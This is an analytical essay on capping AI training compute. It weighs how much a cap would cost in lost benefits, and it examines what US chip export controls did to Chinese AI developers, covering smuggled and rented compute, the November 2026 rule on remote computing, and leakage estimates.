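If companies could no longer carry out their largest training runs, the chips would be free for other uses. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s at the end of 2025. It split its compute that year about evenly between serving users and research and development. In 2024, most of the research share went to experiments rather than final training runs. If that was still true in 2025, final runs used less than a quarter of the total, or at most about 430,000 H100-equivalents. That upper limit would be enough to give more than 100,000 academics four chips each.

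A cap on training runs would not transfer any chips to academics. OpenAI could use the chips freed by the cap to serve more customers or run more experiments below the limit. Serving more customers would help science a little, since cheaper access to existing models would let researchers use them more. Academics who want their own chips mostly lack money, so they would benefit only if chip prices fell a long way or a government paid.

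The surplus might not last, either. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion to compute for 2026, roughly three times what it spent in 2025, and it might order less if it could not train larger models. A cap on hardware would create no surplus, because it limits the chips themselves.

### How large the loss would be

The most serious form of the innovation argument is about people who would die waiting. The Cato Institute says that holding back AI can itself cause harm by slowing life-saving inventions such as self-driving cars and healthcare tools, and it calls the cost of strangling the technology incalculable. It does not estimate the number of deaths, but the structure of an estimate is simple:

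extra deaths = lives saved per year × years of delay × share that depends on models above the cap

Suppose that AI would lead to treatments that save 100,000 people a year, and that a cap would delay all of them by two years. The delay would result in 200,000 deaths that the treatments could have prevented. If only a tenth of the benefit depended on models above the cap, the figure would be 20,000. These numbers are invented, but they show that the disagreement is about how much of the benefit depends on such models. Opponents of caps cannot count every life that AI might save, because researchers could still use existing models and smaller new ones. But stronger general models have already solved problems that weaker ones could not, so supporters cannot assume that a cap would delay nothing.

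Forecasts of economic benefits have the same weakness. A Cato Institute essay cites estimates that AI will add anywhere from 1% to 15% to American GDP over about a decade. These estimates cover all uses of AI, including the call-centre savings at Microsoft that the essay cites as a benefit already achieved.

Qureshi argues from the history of nuclear power. By his account, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission approved no new reactors between the Three Mile Island accident in 1979 and 2012. American nuclear innovation stalled for decades, while the danger of nuclear war remained. The comparison is a good warning about how long a temporary restriction can last. It also shows the limits of the reply about existing models, because the old reactors kept producing electricity but the country lost the benefits of reactors that were never built.

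Qureshi exempts disclosure from this argument, calling reporting rules for large training runs and identity checks on the customers of large data centres eminently reasonable. He objects to restrictions such as licences for open models and the monitoring of all computing chips. On the evidence from scientific models, his objection is weak against a cap of 10^26 and much stronger against one of 10^24. Whether the lost benefits would outweigh the reduction in risk also depends on what people do with the extra time a cap would give them.

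## What chip controls did to Chinese AI development

No country has capped training compute, so most claims about the effects of a cap are predictions. The closest real case is the American export controls on AI chips, which since October 2022 have forced Chinese developers to build models with less compute than they wanted. Their progress is evidence on premise 3, that holding compute down delays new capabilities, and on premise 8, that developers find ways around a limit.

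Unlike a safety cap, the controls bind only one side and aim to keep it behind. In September 2022 Jake Sullivan, then the US national security adviser, said the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible" in advanced chips, according to CSIS's *Did U.S. Semiconductor Export Controls Harm Innovation?* American companies meanwhile kept training larger models, and Chinese developers could learn from them. Under a worldwide cap, developers would have no models above the limit to learn from, so a cap might slow progress more than the controls have.

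The controls also restrict chip purchases, not training runs. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek-R1, Kimi K2 Thinking and Qwen3-235B, three of the best Chinese models of 2025, each took between 4 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^24 FLOP to train. The proposed treaty cap of 10^24 FLOP would have forbidden all three.

The US has repeatedly changed how strict its chip controls are. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming et al., 2026) estimates that the controls created a 23.6-fold performance gap between restricted and unrestricted chips, and that recent policy changes could shrink it to 3.54-fold. In November 2026 the US tightened the controls again with a rule on computing that Chinese companies rent abroad. According to the newsletter ChinaTalk, it is uncertain whether the Commerce Department will enforce that rule.

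### How far behind Chinese models are

Since 2023, Chinese models have trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months, according to Epoch AI. That average can't show what the controls did, because it starts a few months after they began and there is no earlier gap to compare it with. A steady gap could mean that the controls had no effect, or that they stopped Chinese developers from catching up.

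Estimates of the gap from 2026 are mostly close to the average. CAISI (2026), the US government's centre for testing AI models, found that GLM-5.2, released in June by the Chinese company Z.ai, was about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released the previous December. It had estimated that an earlier Chinese model, DeepSeek V4 Pro, was eight months behind, and said the gap was widening. The Decoder, a technology news site, notes that independent measurements showed a roughly constant gap and that CAISI probably has a political agenda.

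Hacking ability is the measure most directly tied to danger. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from Britain's AI Security Institute, reports that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro perform like closed American models released four to seven months earlier. The gap was six to ten months through most of 2025. By this measure, the controls delayed Chinese developers less in 2026 than in 2025.

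The size of the gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares models that anyone can download, many of them Chinese, with the best closed ones. The open models were eight to ten months behind on private tests but only four to six on public ones. Developers can tune a model to a public test, so the private-test figure is probably more reliable.

Some reports express the gap as a percentage, which makes it look much smaller. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put it at 3%, according to Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%*, based on one test, LiveBench, on which a DeepSeek model scored 81.1 and an Anthropic model 83.4. A month later, Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported that the best Chinese model scored 47 on a different index and the best American model 65, a gap of 28%. When the leading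 models all do well on a test, their scores bunch together, and the percentage is a poor measure of how long the follower needs to catch up.

Tom's Hardware also cites an Epoch AI estimate of a gap of six to seven months between GLM-5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5, and reports that it could grow to nine months. Six to nine months is a reasonable estimate of the gap at the end of 2026.

### The delays of November 2026

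Z.ai planned to release its next flagship model, GLM-5.5, in November 2026 but missed the date. Another developer, Moonshot, usually releases a major model every six months, but expects to need a year or longer if it loses all access to overseas computing. Both details come from anonymous sources in a Reuters report published by The Business Times, *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). One source expects Moonshot's next flagship, Kimi K4, around the middle of 2027, whereas the company's usual pace would have meant a January release.

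These delays are weaker evidence about compute than they first appear, because the delay reported so far has more to do with distillation, and the effect of the rule on rented computing is still mostly a prediction. A source attributes Z.ai's delay partly to better safeguards against distillation. The rule took effect only on 19 November, too late to explain much of a delay in a model due that month, although the source thinks it could push the release into 2027. Moonshot's longer interval is a forecast that assumes a complete loss of overseas access.

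Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told VOA (2026) that blocks on distillation mainly affect post-training, and therefore the smaller updates between flagship releases. He said limits on remote computing affect the large pre-training runs that produce the flagships, so their effects take longer to appear.

The rule will also hurt some companies more than others. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance are believed to have large stockpiles of Nvidia chips, according to Hindustan Times, though Tencent's president has said that its model training will slow. Moonshot, Z.ai and DeepSeek have no profitable businesses to support them and must keep releasing models to raise money. A long enough compute shortage could put them out of business. That would entrench large firms, much as critics expect a compute cap to do.

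### From lost chips to months of delay

In November 2026 ChinaTalk published a model of how far the rule on rented computing would set China back. It measures the delay as the extra time Chinese companies would need to reach a given level of available compute because of the rule. The model counts only clusters of more than 2,000 chips, because frontier training needs large clusters. Rented chips make up about a third of Chinese companies' supply in clusters of that size.

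A simpler calculation shows how a loss of chips becomes a length of time. Suppose that China's compute grows g-fold each year, and that the rule always removes the same share, s, of what China would have had:

delay in years = −ln(1 − s) ÷ ln(g)

If the rule cut off the third of China's compute that is rented, and China's compute doubled every year, the delay would be about seven months. If its compute tripled every year, the delay would be a little over four months, because new chips would replace the lost compute sooner.

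In practice the rule will not remove the whole third. How much it stops is the largest unknown in ChinaTalk's model and accounts for about half of the spread in its results. That amount depends on which services the rule covers, how many licences the government grants and how much computing reaches Chinese companies anyway. Each ten percentage points of rented compute that the rule stops would add a bit more than a month of delay by the end of 2028, so stopping 80% instead of 30% would add more than five months.

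ChinaTalk warns that its model measures compute, not capability. The publication expects the capability gap to be narrower than the compute gap, because followers can learn from the leaders, distil their models or steal them. Followers would still need chips to run the resulting models for many users.

As a rough estimate based on work by Ho and colleagues, a developer that loses a third of its training compute gives up 0.168 × ln(1.5), or about 0.07 points on their capability scale. The leading models gained about 0.55 points a year, so the loss equals about six weeks of progress, even though the delay in compute might be seven months. This conversion assumes that methods keep improving at the same rate, which is doubtful if the developer also has fewer chips for experiments. It would also understate the loss for a company like Moonshot, which depends on overseas chips for much more than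 a third of its training.

### Money, copying and chips that got through

Chinese developers have less money than their American rivals, as well as fewer chips. In testimony to a congressional committee, Chan (2026) compared Alibaba's plan to invest over $53 billion in AI over three years with the roughly $80 billion that Microsoft spent in 2025. Without the controls, Chinese companies could have bought better chips, but probably still fewer than their American rivals, so attributing the whole gap to the controls would exaggerate their effect.

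Distillation helps Chinese developers keep up, which makes the controls look weaker than they are. Anthropic said in September 2026 that it had linked nearly 200 million exchanges with its models to suspected distillation by developers including Alibaba, Moonshot and Z.ai. Moonshot has denied that distillation explains the performance of its Kimi K3 model and credits changes to the model's architecture. Chan thinks distillation provides only limited help, since Chinese laboratories also publish innovations that American researchers recognise as genuine.

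Distillation is hard to stop when only some companies block it well. As Anthropic's and OpenAI's models became harder to copy, Moonshot began distilling models from Google and Meta, according to a source cited by The Business Times. Chinese companies have also obtained restricted chips by smuggling them or renting them abroad, so the controls withheld less compute than they appear to on paper.

The controls partly cause some of Chinese laboratories' other disadvantages. Qian reports in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing* that these laboratories struggle to recruit researchers working in the United States. Pay is about an eighth of the American level, and a shortage of compute leaves researchers less free to try new ideas. If the chip shortage keeps good researchers away, a comparison that adjusts for talent will understate the effect of the controls.

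At a conference in Beijing in January 2026, Chinese executives named limited computing power and the export controls as major obstacles, according to The Decoder's *Chinese AI industry admits US remains ahead for now*. They estimated that American computing infrastructure is 10 to 100 times the size of China's. Justin Lin, who led Alibaba's Qwen models, gave a Chinese company less than a 20% chance of overtaking OpenAI or Anthropic within three to five years. Chan concludes that the controls have slowed Chinese AI in the near term but are unlikely to stop it in the long run. Chan is probably right about the near term, though nobody has determined how many months of delay the controls caused.

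### DeepSeek and the case for scarcity

In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model that performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (Abiri, 2025) puts its training cost at about $6 million, against roughly $100 million for American competitors, and argues that hardware constraints forced Chinese developers to pioneer efficient methods. If so, chip controls may have helped the companies they were meant to hold back.

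The $6 million figure is believable as the cost of a final training run. At 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, R1's 4 × 10^24 FLOP would take about 2.8 million H100-hours, which would cost about $5 million at $1.80 an hour. This estimate excludes failed experiments, staff and earlier models, and Abiri acknowledges that the full development cost was probably much higher.

DeepSeek built R1 on good chips. *U.S. Technological Containment and the Rise of China's Open AI Ecosystem* (Jin, Kunievsky and colleagues, 2026) reports that the company used the H800, which Nvidia designed for the Chinese market to comply with the first controls. The H800 does the arithmetic for AI training about as fast as an H100 but exchanges data with other chips more slowly, a weakness DeepSeek's engineers had to work around. Their success is weak evidence of what they could have done without good chips.

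Epoch AI's figures show how unusual the efficiency was. Several of the compute totals are estimates.

| Model | Developer | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Capability score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek (China) | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10^24 | 139.3 |
| Grok 3 | xAI (US) | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10^26 | 138.7 |
| gpt-oss-120b | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 4.9 × 10^24 | 139.6 |
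| GPT-5 | OpenAI (US) | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10^25 | 150.0 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot (China) | November 2025 | 4.2 × 10^24 | 145.1 |

DeepSeek's R1 matched Grok 3 with nearly 90 times less compute. But OpenAI, which faced no chip controls, reached the same score seven months later with about as much compute as DeepSeek used, so a developer doesn't need a chip shortage to become efficient. The Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking then scored more than five points higher with slightly less compute. That suggests Chinese developers are unusually good at saving compute, although distillation may explain part of it. Most American developers also don't publish the totals needed for a fair comparison.

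Even if a shortage of chips made DeepSeek more efficient, it may not have left the company better off. With more chips, DeepSeek could have applied the same methods to a larger model or tested more ideas. The right comparison is with how DeepSeek would have done with all the chips it wanted, which nobody can observe.

People who make this argument nearly always cite DeepSeek, although China has over 1,100 language models, according to Mint. Citing one success also leaves out the projects that failed for lack of compute. Chan says Chinese developers pursue efficiency largely out of necessity, which he attributes to weaker domestic chips and a shortage of capital as well as the controls. A start-up with little money would have had to economise even without the controls.

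### Whether restrictions make firms innovate

The best evidence that export controls can stimulate research comes from a 2007 American rule that restricted exports to China of products with both civilian and military uses. The draft rule covered 77 product categories, but officials later removed 18. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) compared Chinese firms that had imported products on the final list with firms that had imported only products removed from the draft.

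The affected firms increased their research spending by 49% and their patent applications by 41%. Their Chinese suppliers filed more than four times as many patents related to the restricted products. The comparison is good but imperfect because officials decided which products to remove partly by military usefulness, so the Chinese government may have had its own reasons to support firms that used the remaining products.

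The increase in research does not show that Chinese firms caught up. The affected firms' imports of controlled products from all countries fell by 55%, and the number of patents does not show whether their new technology was as good as what they had lost. *U.S.–China trade conflicts and R&D investment* similarly found that being put on the Entity List, an American blacklist of foreign companies, increased Chinese firms' research spending relative to their size by about 17%, but had little or even a negative effect on what the research produced.

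Abiri's article cites another study, which readers can easily mistake for evidence about Chinese firms. Just after saying that Chinese firms responded to the controls by innovating faster, the article reports that a study of thirty semiconductor companies found higher research spending and more patents among those affected. Abiri takes this as a sign that the controls strengthened competitive capabilities. But the cited study, by Andreas Schumacher at CSIS, covers companies from the United States and allied countries. They are the sellers that lost Chinese customers, and the study contains no evidence about how Chinese firms responded.

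Schumacher used companies' statements to investors to identify which ones the controls had affected. He then compared the companies' research spending in the two years before and after each set of controls. After the October 2022 controls, spending rose 68% at the affected companies and 27% at the others. Patents for the later period were not yet public, so the patent result comes only from the 2019 restrictions on Huawei, after which filings rose 21% at affected companies and 12% at the others.

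The study shows that the controls did not visibly stop these companies from investing in research. Schumacher recognises that it can't show the controls caused the increase. The 2022 controls targeted chips for AI data centres, so the affected companies were also the ones that gained most from the AI boom. Schumacher also chose the thirty companies from a stock index as it stood in September 2024, which favours companies that had done well by then. The study weakens the claim that export controls stifle innovation at home, but it provides no evidence about a cap that would also stop those companies' American customers from training large models.

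### Open models and cheaper methods

The controls may have changed what kind of AI China develops, as well as how fast it develops it. Jin and colleagues looked for such a change in policy documents, model releases, scientific papers, American patents and activity on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They were especially interested in open models, which users can run on their own machines without depending on a foreign company.

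In their main test, Jin and colleagues counted forks, the copies that programmers make of a GitHub project in order to work on it. They compared forks before and after four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of August 2022, the chip controls of October 2022 and October 2023, and a revision of the export rules in December 2024. Weekly forks of projects related to language models rose by 143 per thousand projects in China and by 12 per thousand in the United States. The researchers also compared these projects with unrelated ones to account for general changes in how much each country used GitHub.

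The difference is large, but Jin and colleagues assigned forks to countries crudely. They counted every fork in the first 18 hours of the day as Chinese and every later one as American. If the hours are in Universal Time, which GitHub's public records use, the Chinese total includes forks made during the European working day and the American morning. The choice of events is also debatable, since the CHIPS Act mainly subsidised American chipmaking. The release of DeepSeek's V3 model about three weeks after the December 2024 event could have increased Chinese interest in language models regardless of US policy.

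Jin and colleagues also found that after the 2022 controls China published more papers, relative to the United States, on subjects such as compressing models and running them efficiently. They compared the number of papers from each country, not the share of each country's research on these subjects. If a tenth of AI papers in both countries concern efficiency, and China's total grows by 1,000 while the American total stays the same, China gains 100 efficiency papers relative to the United States with no change in what its researchers prefer to study. China's output of AI papers did grow quickly in this period, so some of the measured shift may just reflect that growth.

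The technical evidence better supports the claim that Chinese developers turned towards efficiency. According to Chan, DeepSeek developed a form of sparse attention that reduces compute and memory use, and Z.ai adopted it. Moonshot built a version of its Kimi model that stores each number in four bits, which makes it cheaper to run. American companies work on the same techniques, but Chan considers them much more central to Chinese research.

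Chinese AI developers had reasons to be open before the chip controls. The Chinese government was encouraging open collaboration by 2015, and Jin and colleagues themselves say that both China and the United States had policies favouring open-source AI before the controls. Offering free models also helps companies win users abroad when they cannot easily compete with American ones on performance. The controls probably strengthened a trend that had already begun.

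If developers responded similarly to a safety cap, sharing more of their work because compute was scarce, the cap could delay a dangerous capability but spread it more widely afterwards. Nobody can recall an open model once people have downloaded it.

### Chinese chips as a substitute

Measured by market share, Chinese companies are quickly replacing Nvidia's chips. Domestic chips made up 41% of China's AI chip market in 2025, and about half of those sales were Huawei's, according to figures Chan cites from the research firm IDC. Nvidia had at least 90% of the market before 2023. The bank UBS thinks domestic companies could supply nearly 90% of China's AI processors in 2028, Hindustan Times reports.

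Domestic chips' share of the Chinese market also rises when foreign chips disappear, so a growing share doesn't mean that China has enough chips. The Chinese government has contributed to that disappearance by in effect blocking imports of Nvidia's H200, which the United States had approved for sale, to make companies buy local alternatives. China has therefore chosen part of the current shortage in order to become independent of foreign chips later.

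The domestic chips are still much slower than Nvidia's. Huawei's forthcoming Ascend 950DT can perform 2 × 10^15 low-precision operations per second, compared with at least 35 × 10^15 for Nvidia's Rubin R200, according to Tom's Hardware. The Nvidia chip also has twice the memory and moves data in and out of it about five times as fast. Huawei compensates by connecting hundreds of chips into one system, which uses more electricity for the same work. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but Qian points out that cheap power can't make up for a lack of chips.

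China's main difficulty is making enough advanced chips. Its factories can't buy ASML's extreme ultraviolet machines, so they use older equipment and pass each wafer through it several times, which raises costs and ruins more chips. They aim to increase advanced production fivefold within one to two years. Memory is another bottleneck. China's CXMT has begun making a type of high-speed memory that South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of the output is usable. A laboratory in Shenzhen has built a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine, but Chan expects commercial use to be years away.

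It is uncertain how much of this effort the controls caused, because China had already set out in 2014 to become a world leader in semiconductors by 2030. But Chan credits the American restrictions with making self-sufficiency a priority for the whole supply chain, and thinks they may speed up Chinese chipmaking in the long term. CSIS's *China’s Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* also attributes a major shift towards domestic suppliers to the controls. However, it finds the shift clearest in older types of chip, where Chinese capacity had been growing faster than world demand since 2014, so it is weak evidence about the advanced chips that frontier training needs.

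Whether Chinese developers can train a leading model entirely on Chinese chips will matter more than market share. Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei to make this possible. Paul Triolo, a partner at the consulting firm DGA-Albright Stonebridge Group, told VOA that 2027 will be critical in showing whether domestic systems can sustain long training runs at close to Western performance. If they can, the United States will lose much of its power to withhold compute from China, and any later agreement to limit AI for safety would have to include China.

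## Where restricted computing goes

While China's chipmakers try to catch up, Chinese developers still use restricted American chips, either smuggled into China or rented in foreign data centres. Both are forms of leakage (restricted activity that continues elsewhere or by other means). A simple measure is the share of the restricted compute that reappears:

leakage = compute that reappears elsewhere ÷ compute that the limit removes

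If a country shuts down data centres with 100,000 H100-equivalents and companies install 60,000 abroad to replace them, leakage is 60% and the world total falls by 40,000. If leakage were 100%, the limit would move the compute abroad without reducing the total. Premise 4 of the case for limits holds only if leakage is low, and premise 8 of the case against them is a prediction that it will be high.

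What counts as leakage depends on the purpose of the limit. The export controls leak when Chinese companies get compute some other way. A safety cap is meant to reduce the compute anyone can use, so it leaks if anybody takes up the restricted compute. Judged as a safety cap, the export controls have probably leaked almost completely, because Nvidia had other customers for nearly every chip it could not sell to China.

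### Smuggled chips

Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a median of 660,000. That median is about as much compute as the American company xAI had at the time.

The range is wide because most smuggling goes unseen. Epoch AI started with indictments and press investigations, which allege that nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents were diverted. It assumed that such reports catch about a quarter of the total, though the true share could be anywhere from 10% to 80%. After adjusting for false allegations and chips that never arrived, it reached a median estimate of about 530,000. It also multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the volume each one handles, and got about 700,000. The two methods share some evidence, so their rough agreement is weaker confirmation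 than it would be if they were independent.

ChinaTalk had earlier estimated 452,000. For 2025, Epoch AI estimates about 30% more smuggled chips than ChinaTalk but 54% more computing power, because it assumes that more of them were Nvidia's newest. One B200 counts as about 2.5 H100s, so a small change in the assumed mix of chips has a large effect on total computing power.

A later estimate is higher still. In *No Red Flags*, written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That would be enough power for 1.2 million H100s at 1.25 kilowatts each. The figure isn't directly comparable with Epoch AI's, since it dates from late 2026 and newer chips do more computing per watt.

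### Rented chips

Renting was the larger channel, and for most of this period American officials treated it as legal. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the Commerce Department had advised that its export rules did not apply to providing computing capacity as a service, because the provider ships nothing to the user. *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?* points out that licences for Nvidia's H200 reportedly limited each Chinese customer to 75,000 chips, while nothing limited how many better chips the same customer could rent.

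ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* tried to count every source of Chinese compute in April 2026.

| Source | H100-equivalents | Range | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1.8 million | 36% |
| Made in China | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1.1 million | 32% |
| Bought legally from foreign companies | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 | 16% |
| Smuggled | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1.3 million | 16% |

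The total is about 2.8 million. ChinaTalk also estimated it from the computing that Chinese AI companies need and got nearly the same answer, though with a good deal of guesswork.

Smuggled and rented chips together come to about 1.5 million H100-equivalents, just over half of the total. This share can't be treated as a leakage rate, because nobody knows how many restricted chips Chinese companies would have bought without the controls. Leakage was about 50% if they would have bought 3 million, but only about 25% if they would have bought 6 million, in which case the controls blocked far more chips than they let through.

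### Why the published shares disagree

Epoch AI estimates that smuggled chips make up roughly a third of China's compute, while ChinaTalk's figures imply 16%. Much of the difference arises because Epoch AI counts only chips inside China, whereas ChinaTalk also counts chips rented abroad. Without the rented chips, ChinaTalk's smuggled share rises to 25%. Epoch AI's higher estimate of smuggling explains most of the remaining gap.

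ChinaTalk's figures for renting also appear to conflict. The rented share fell from more than a third in its April estimate to roughly a fifth in November, while the amount rented seems to have grown from about 1.03 million H100-equivalents to about 1.2 million. If 1.2 million is a fifth of the total, the total is about 6 million, more than twice the April figure. China added chips in those seven months, but part of the increase comes from a new model ChinaTalk built for its estimates. Rented chips make up a larger share, about a third, of the compute in clusters large enough for frontier training, since they tend to be in bigger clusters than Chinese-made chips.

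The share of large clusters is more useful for a rule about frontier training, while the share of all computing is better for judging how much China has available to serve customers.

### The growth of Johor

Most of the rented compute that researchers can locate is in Johor, the Malaysian state across the strait from Singapore. ChinaTalk used Epoch AI's data to track overseas sites with likely Chinese tenants, and found about 94% of their compute at three data centres in Johor. Most of the rest was at a site run by the American company Oracle on the Indonesian island of Batam. From January to October 2026, the Johor and Batam sites added about 700,000 H100-equivalents, enough for seven simultaneous training runs of 10^26 FLOP, each taking about a month.

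National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) describes the same shift in trade figures. As the United States tightened its controls on China, Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became regular members of the top ten importers of advanced AI chips. Some of those chips serve local and American customers, so not all of the increase is leakage. But Chinese demand was large and growing. ByteDance and Alibaba applied to put 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand, which would have roughly doubled China's pool of rented computing. The Commerce Department returned the applications without acting on them.

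### The attempt to limit chips by country

The US government had a plan to contain this growth almost two years earlier. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Framework, which sorted the world into three groups. Eighteen close allies could buy AI chips almost freely, while China, Russia and other countries under arms embargoes could buy practically none. Every other country, including Malaysia and Singapore, was limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 H100s through 2027, though particular companies could exceed this limit with special approval. The rule also required licences to export the weights (the trained parameters) of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more, as the trade law firm Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg explains.

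In ten months of 2026, the Johor and Batam sites added 14 times the framework's allowance for one country. According to TechSpot, the framework would also have treated leasing restricted chips to Chinese customers overseas as a violation of export controls.

The framework never took effect in practice, so it provides no evidence about how well country limits work. Most companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply, according to Hogan Lovells' *U.S. Department of Commerce expands controls on advanced semiconductors* (2025). Days before that deadline, the Trump administration announced that it was rescinding the framework and would not enforce it. The formal repeal came only with the rule of November 2026, according to Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026).

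Critics argued that the limits would drive buyers to China. Brad Smith, the president of Microsoft, wrote in February 2025 that countries in the middle group would look elsewhere for AI infrastructure, and that it was obvious where they would turn. Microsoft had a commercial interest in selling to those countries, but the concern is reasonable. If a buyer replaces American chips with Chinese ones, it still gets the compute, and the United States can no longer attach conditions to it.

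In 2025 and 2026, however, China had few good chips to sell. According to ChinaTalk's April count, all the AI chips Chinese companies had ever made had less computing power than Chinese companies were renting abroad. With so few chips, China can't easily supply Malaysia or Brazil as well. Smith's argument will become stronger if Chinese factories increase production as fast as planned.

Buyers can also turn to Chinese models without buying Chinese chips. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) examines the US directive of June 2026 that restricted foreigners' access to two Anthropic models. Anthropic could not quickly separate foreign users from American ones, so it disabled the models for everyone, and businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning. Woodward and Rogoyski recommend that smaller countries protect themselves partly by using open models,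 and Chinese companies now lead in releasing them. American restrictions on access can therefore create demand for Chinese AI even while Chinese chips are scarce.

### The rule of November 2026

On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department issued a rule on rented computing, which took effect three days later. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) explains that the rule's main requirement is a licence for sending advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the supplier knows that the centre provides, or expects to provide, Chinese companies with more than a certain amount of computing. The requirement also covers companies in other arms-embargoed countries and foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. Data centres that operate together as a network count as one.

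The rule expresses the amount in total processing performance (TPP), which is a chip's top speed in trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits in each number it handles. For an H100 this is:

989 × 16 ≈ 15,800

The rule's threshold is 12 million, so:

12,000,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 760 H100s

If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, 760 of them would need 38 days for a training run of 10^24 FLOP, the proposed treaty cap. They would need about five months to train a model the size of DeepSeek-R1, and more than a year to reach 10^25 FLOP. The rule therefore allows experiments and small models but makes frontier training too slow to be competitive.

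Data centres that already serve Chinese customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence, and an application alone is not enough. Suppliers must find out who their customers' customers are. If a data centre won't answer, the rule presumes that the supplier knows about the restricted use. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil, except for companies headquartered in the United States that meet reporting requirements.

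ChinaTalk identifies several possible gaps in the rule. The rule does not cover data centres inside the United States, though ChinaTalk expects the government to clarify this. It also exempts computing used only for commercial recommender systems, the software that chooses which videos or products to show. DayOne, which runs the two largest Johor sites, gets 69% of its revenue from one company, probably ByteDance, so a generous reading of that exemption could spare much of the compute that the rule targets. Finally, the government will judge licence applications case by case and has published no criteria for doing so.

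### First responses

The rule immediately affected contracts. Moonshot abandoned a $150 million deal to rent Nvidia's B300 chips in Indonesia, according to The Jakarta Post's *Chinese AI firm Moonshot reportedly scraps $150m chip deal in Indonesia* (2026). It had agreed to pay about half the price in advance rather than the typical 15%, which suggests it wanted the chips badly. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026) reports that SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule.

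Some suppliers have gone further than the rule requires. Leon reports in *Nvidia Sellers Cut Off Cloud Providers That Rent Even a Single GPU* that Nvidia's sellers used to refuse only cloud companies that rented more than half of their chips to Chinese customers. They now refuse any that rent to Chinese customers at all. Nvidia also told manufacturers to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries named in the rule, and Nanos and colleagues report that banks have paused loans for related projects.

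Moonshot was already looking for computing capacity in Europe before the rule came out. Hess (2026) reported the search on 6 November, ten days earlier, in *Moonshot AI reportedly seeking access to Nvidia GPUs through European neoclouds*. Reuters later reported, in an article carried by The Business Times, that the company had stepped up its efforts. According to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI lab Moonshot reportedly looked at European data centers*, Moonshot mainly wanted computing for inference but also asked about clusters for training.

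The rule applies to data centres anywhere outside the United States, so moving to Europe would not avoid it. A European company could still rent Moonshot up to 760 H100s' worth of computing without a licence, but this amount is more useful for serving customers than for training a flagship model. Industry insiders told the Hindustan Times that large enough clusters will be hard to find (*China's AI Firms Are Addicted to Nvidia Chips*).

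Other companies are turning to Chinese chips. Executives at Tencent and Alibaba told investors that Chinese laboratories will increasingly have to rely on domestic chips, according to The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs*. SemiAnalysis expects that Chinese laboratories may train models in China and run them in overseas data centres.

Meanwhile, the chips that Chinese companies lost are going to other users. Asian cloud companies have begun offering their servers to American buyers, and Leon reports that the price of renting a B300 fell by about 7% in a month. The rule may have taken a great deal of computing away from Chinese developers, but it has made the same computing slightly cheaper for their competitors. That is a success for a government trying to stay ahead of China, but the rule has achieved very little for someone who wants less frontier training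 worldwide.

All of this happened within three weeks of the rule, and it could reverse if the government grants licences freely or doesn't enforce the February deadline. According to Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, a middle path between robust enforcement and deal-making with China is more likely than either.

### Bitcoin, Singapore and American towns

China's ban on bitcoin mining shows how quickly computing can move. Bitcoin miners use specialised chips to compete at solving numerical puzzles, and the winner receives new coins. The Chinese government cracked down on mining in May and June 2021. The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research group that estimates where mining takes place, published figures from before and after the crackdown.

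| Country | Share of bitcoin computing, April 2021 | Share, January 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 46% | 21% |
| United States | 17% | 38% |
| Kazakhstan | 8% | 13% |

The world total fell by 38% in June 2021 but had recovered by the end of the year. Leakage was therefore low at first and close to 100% after about six months, although miners would have added some of the new machines without a ban. The ban worked only partly within China. The Centre's estimate of the country's share fell to zero in July but was back above 20% by September, apparently because many miners had kept operating in secret.

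Bitcoin is close to a worst case for leakage. The network pays out a fixed number of coins about every ten minutes, however many miners compete, so each machine that shut down in China raised the earnings of those still running elsewhere. Restricting AI computing has a similar but weaker effect when it lowers chip prices outside the restricted area.

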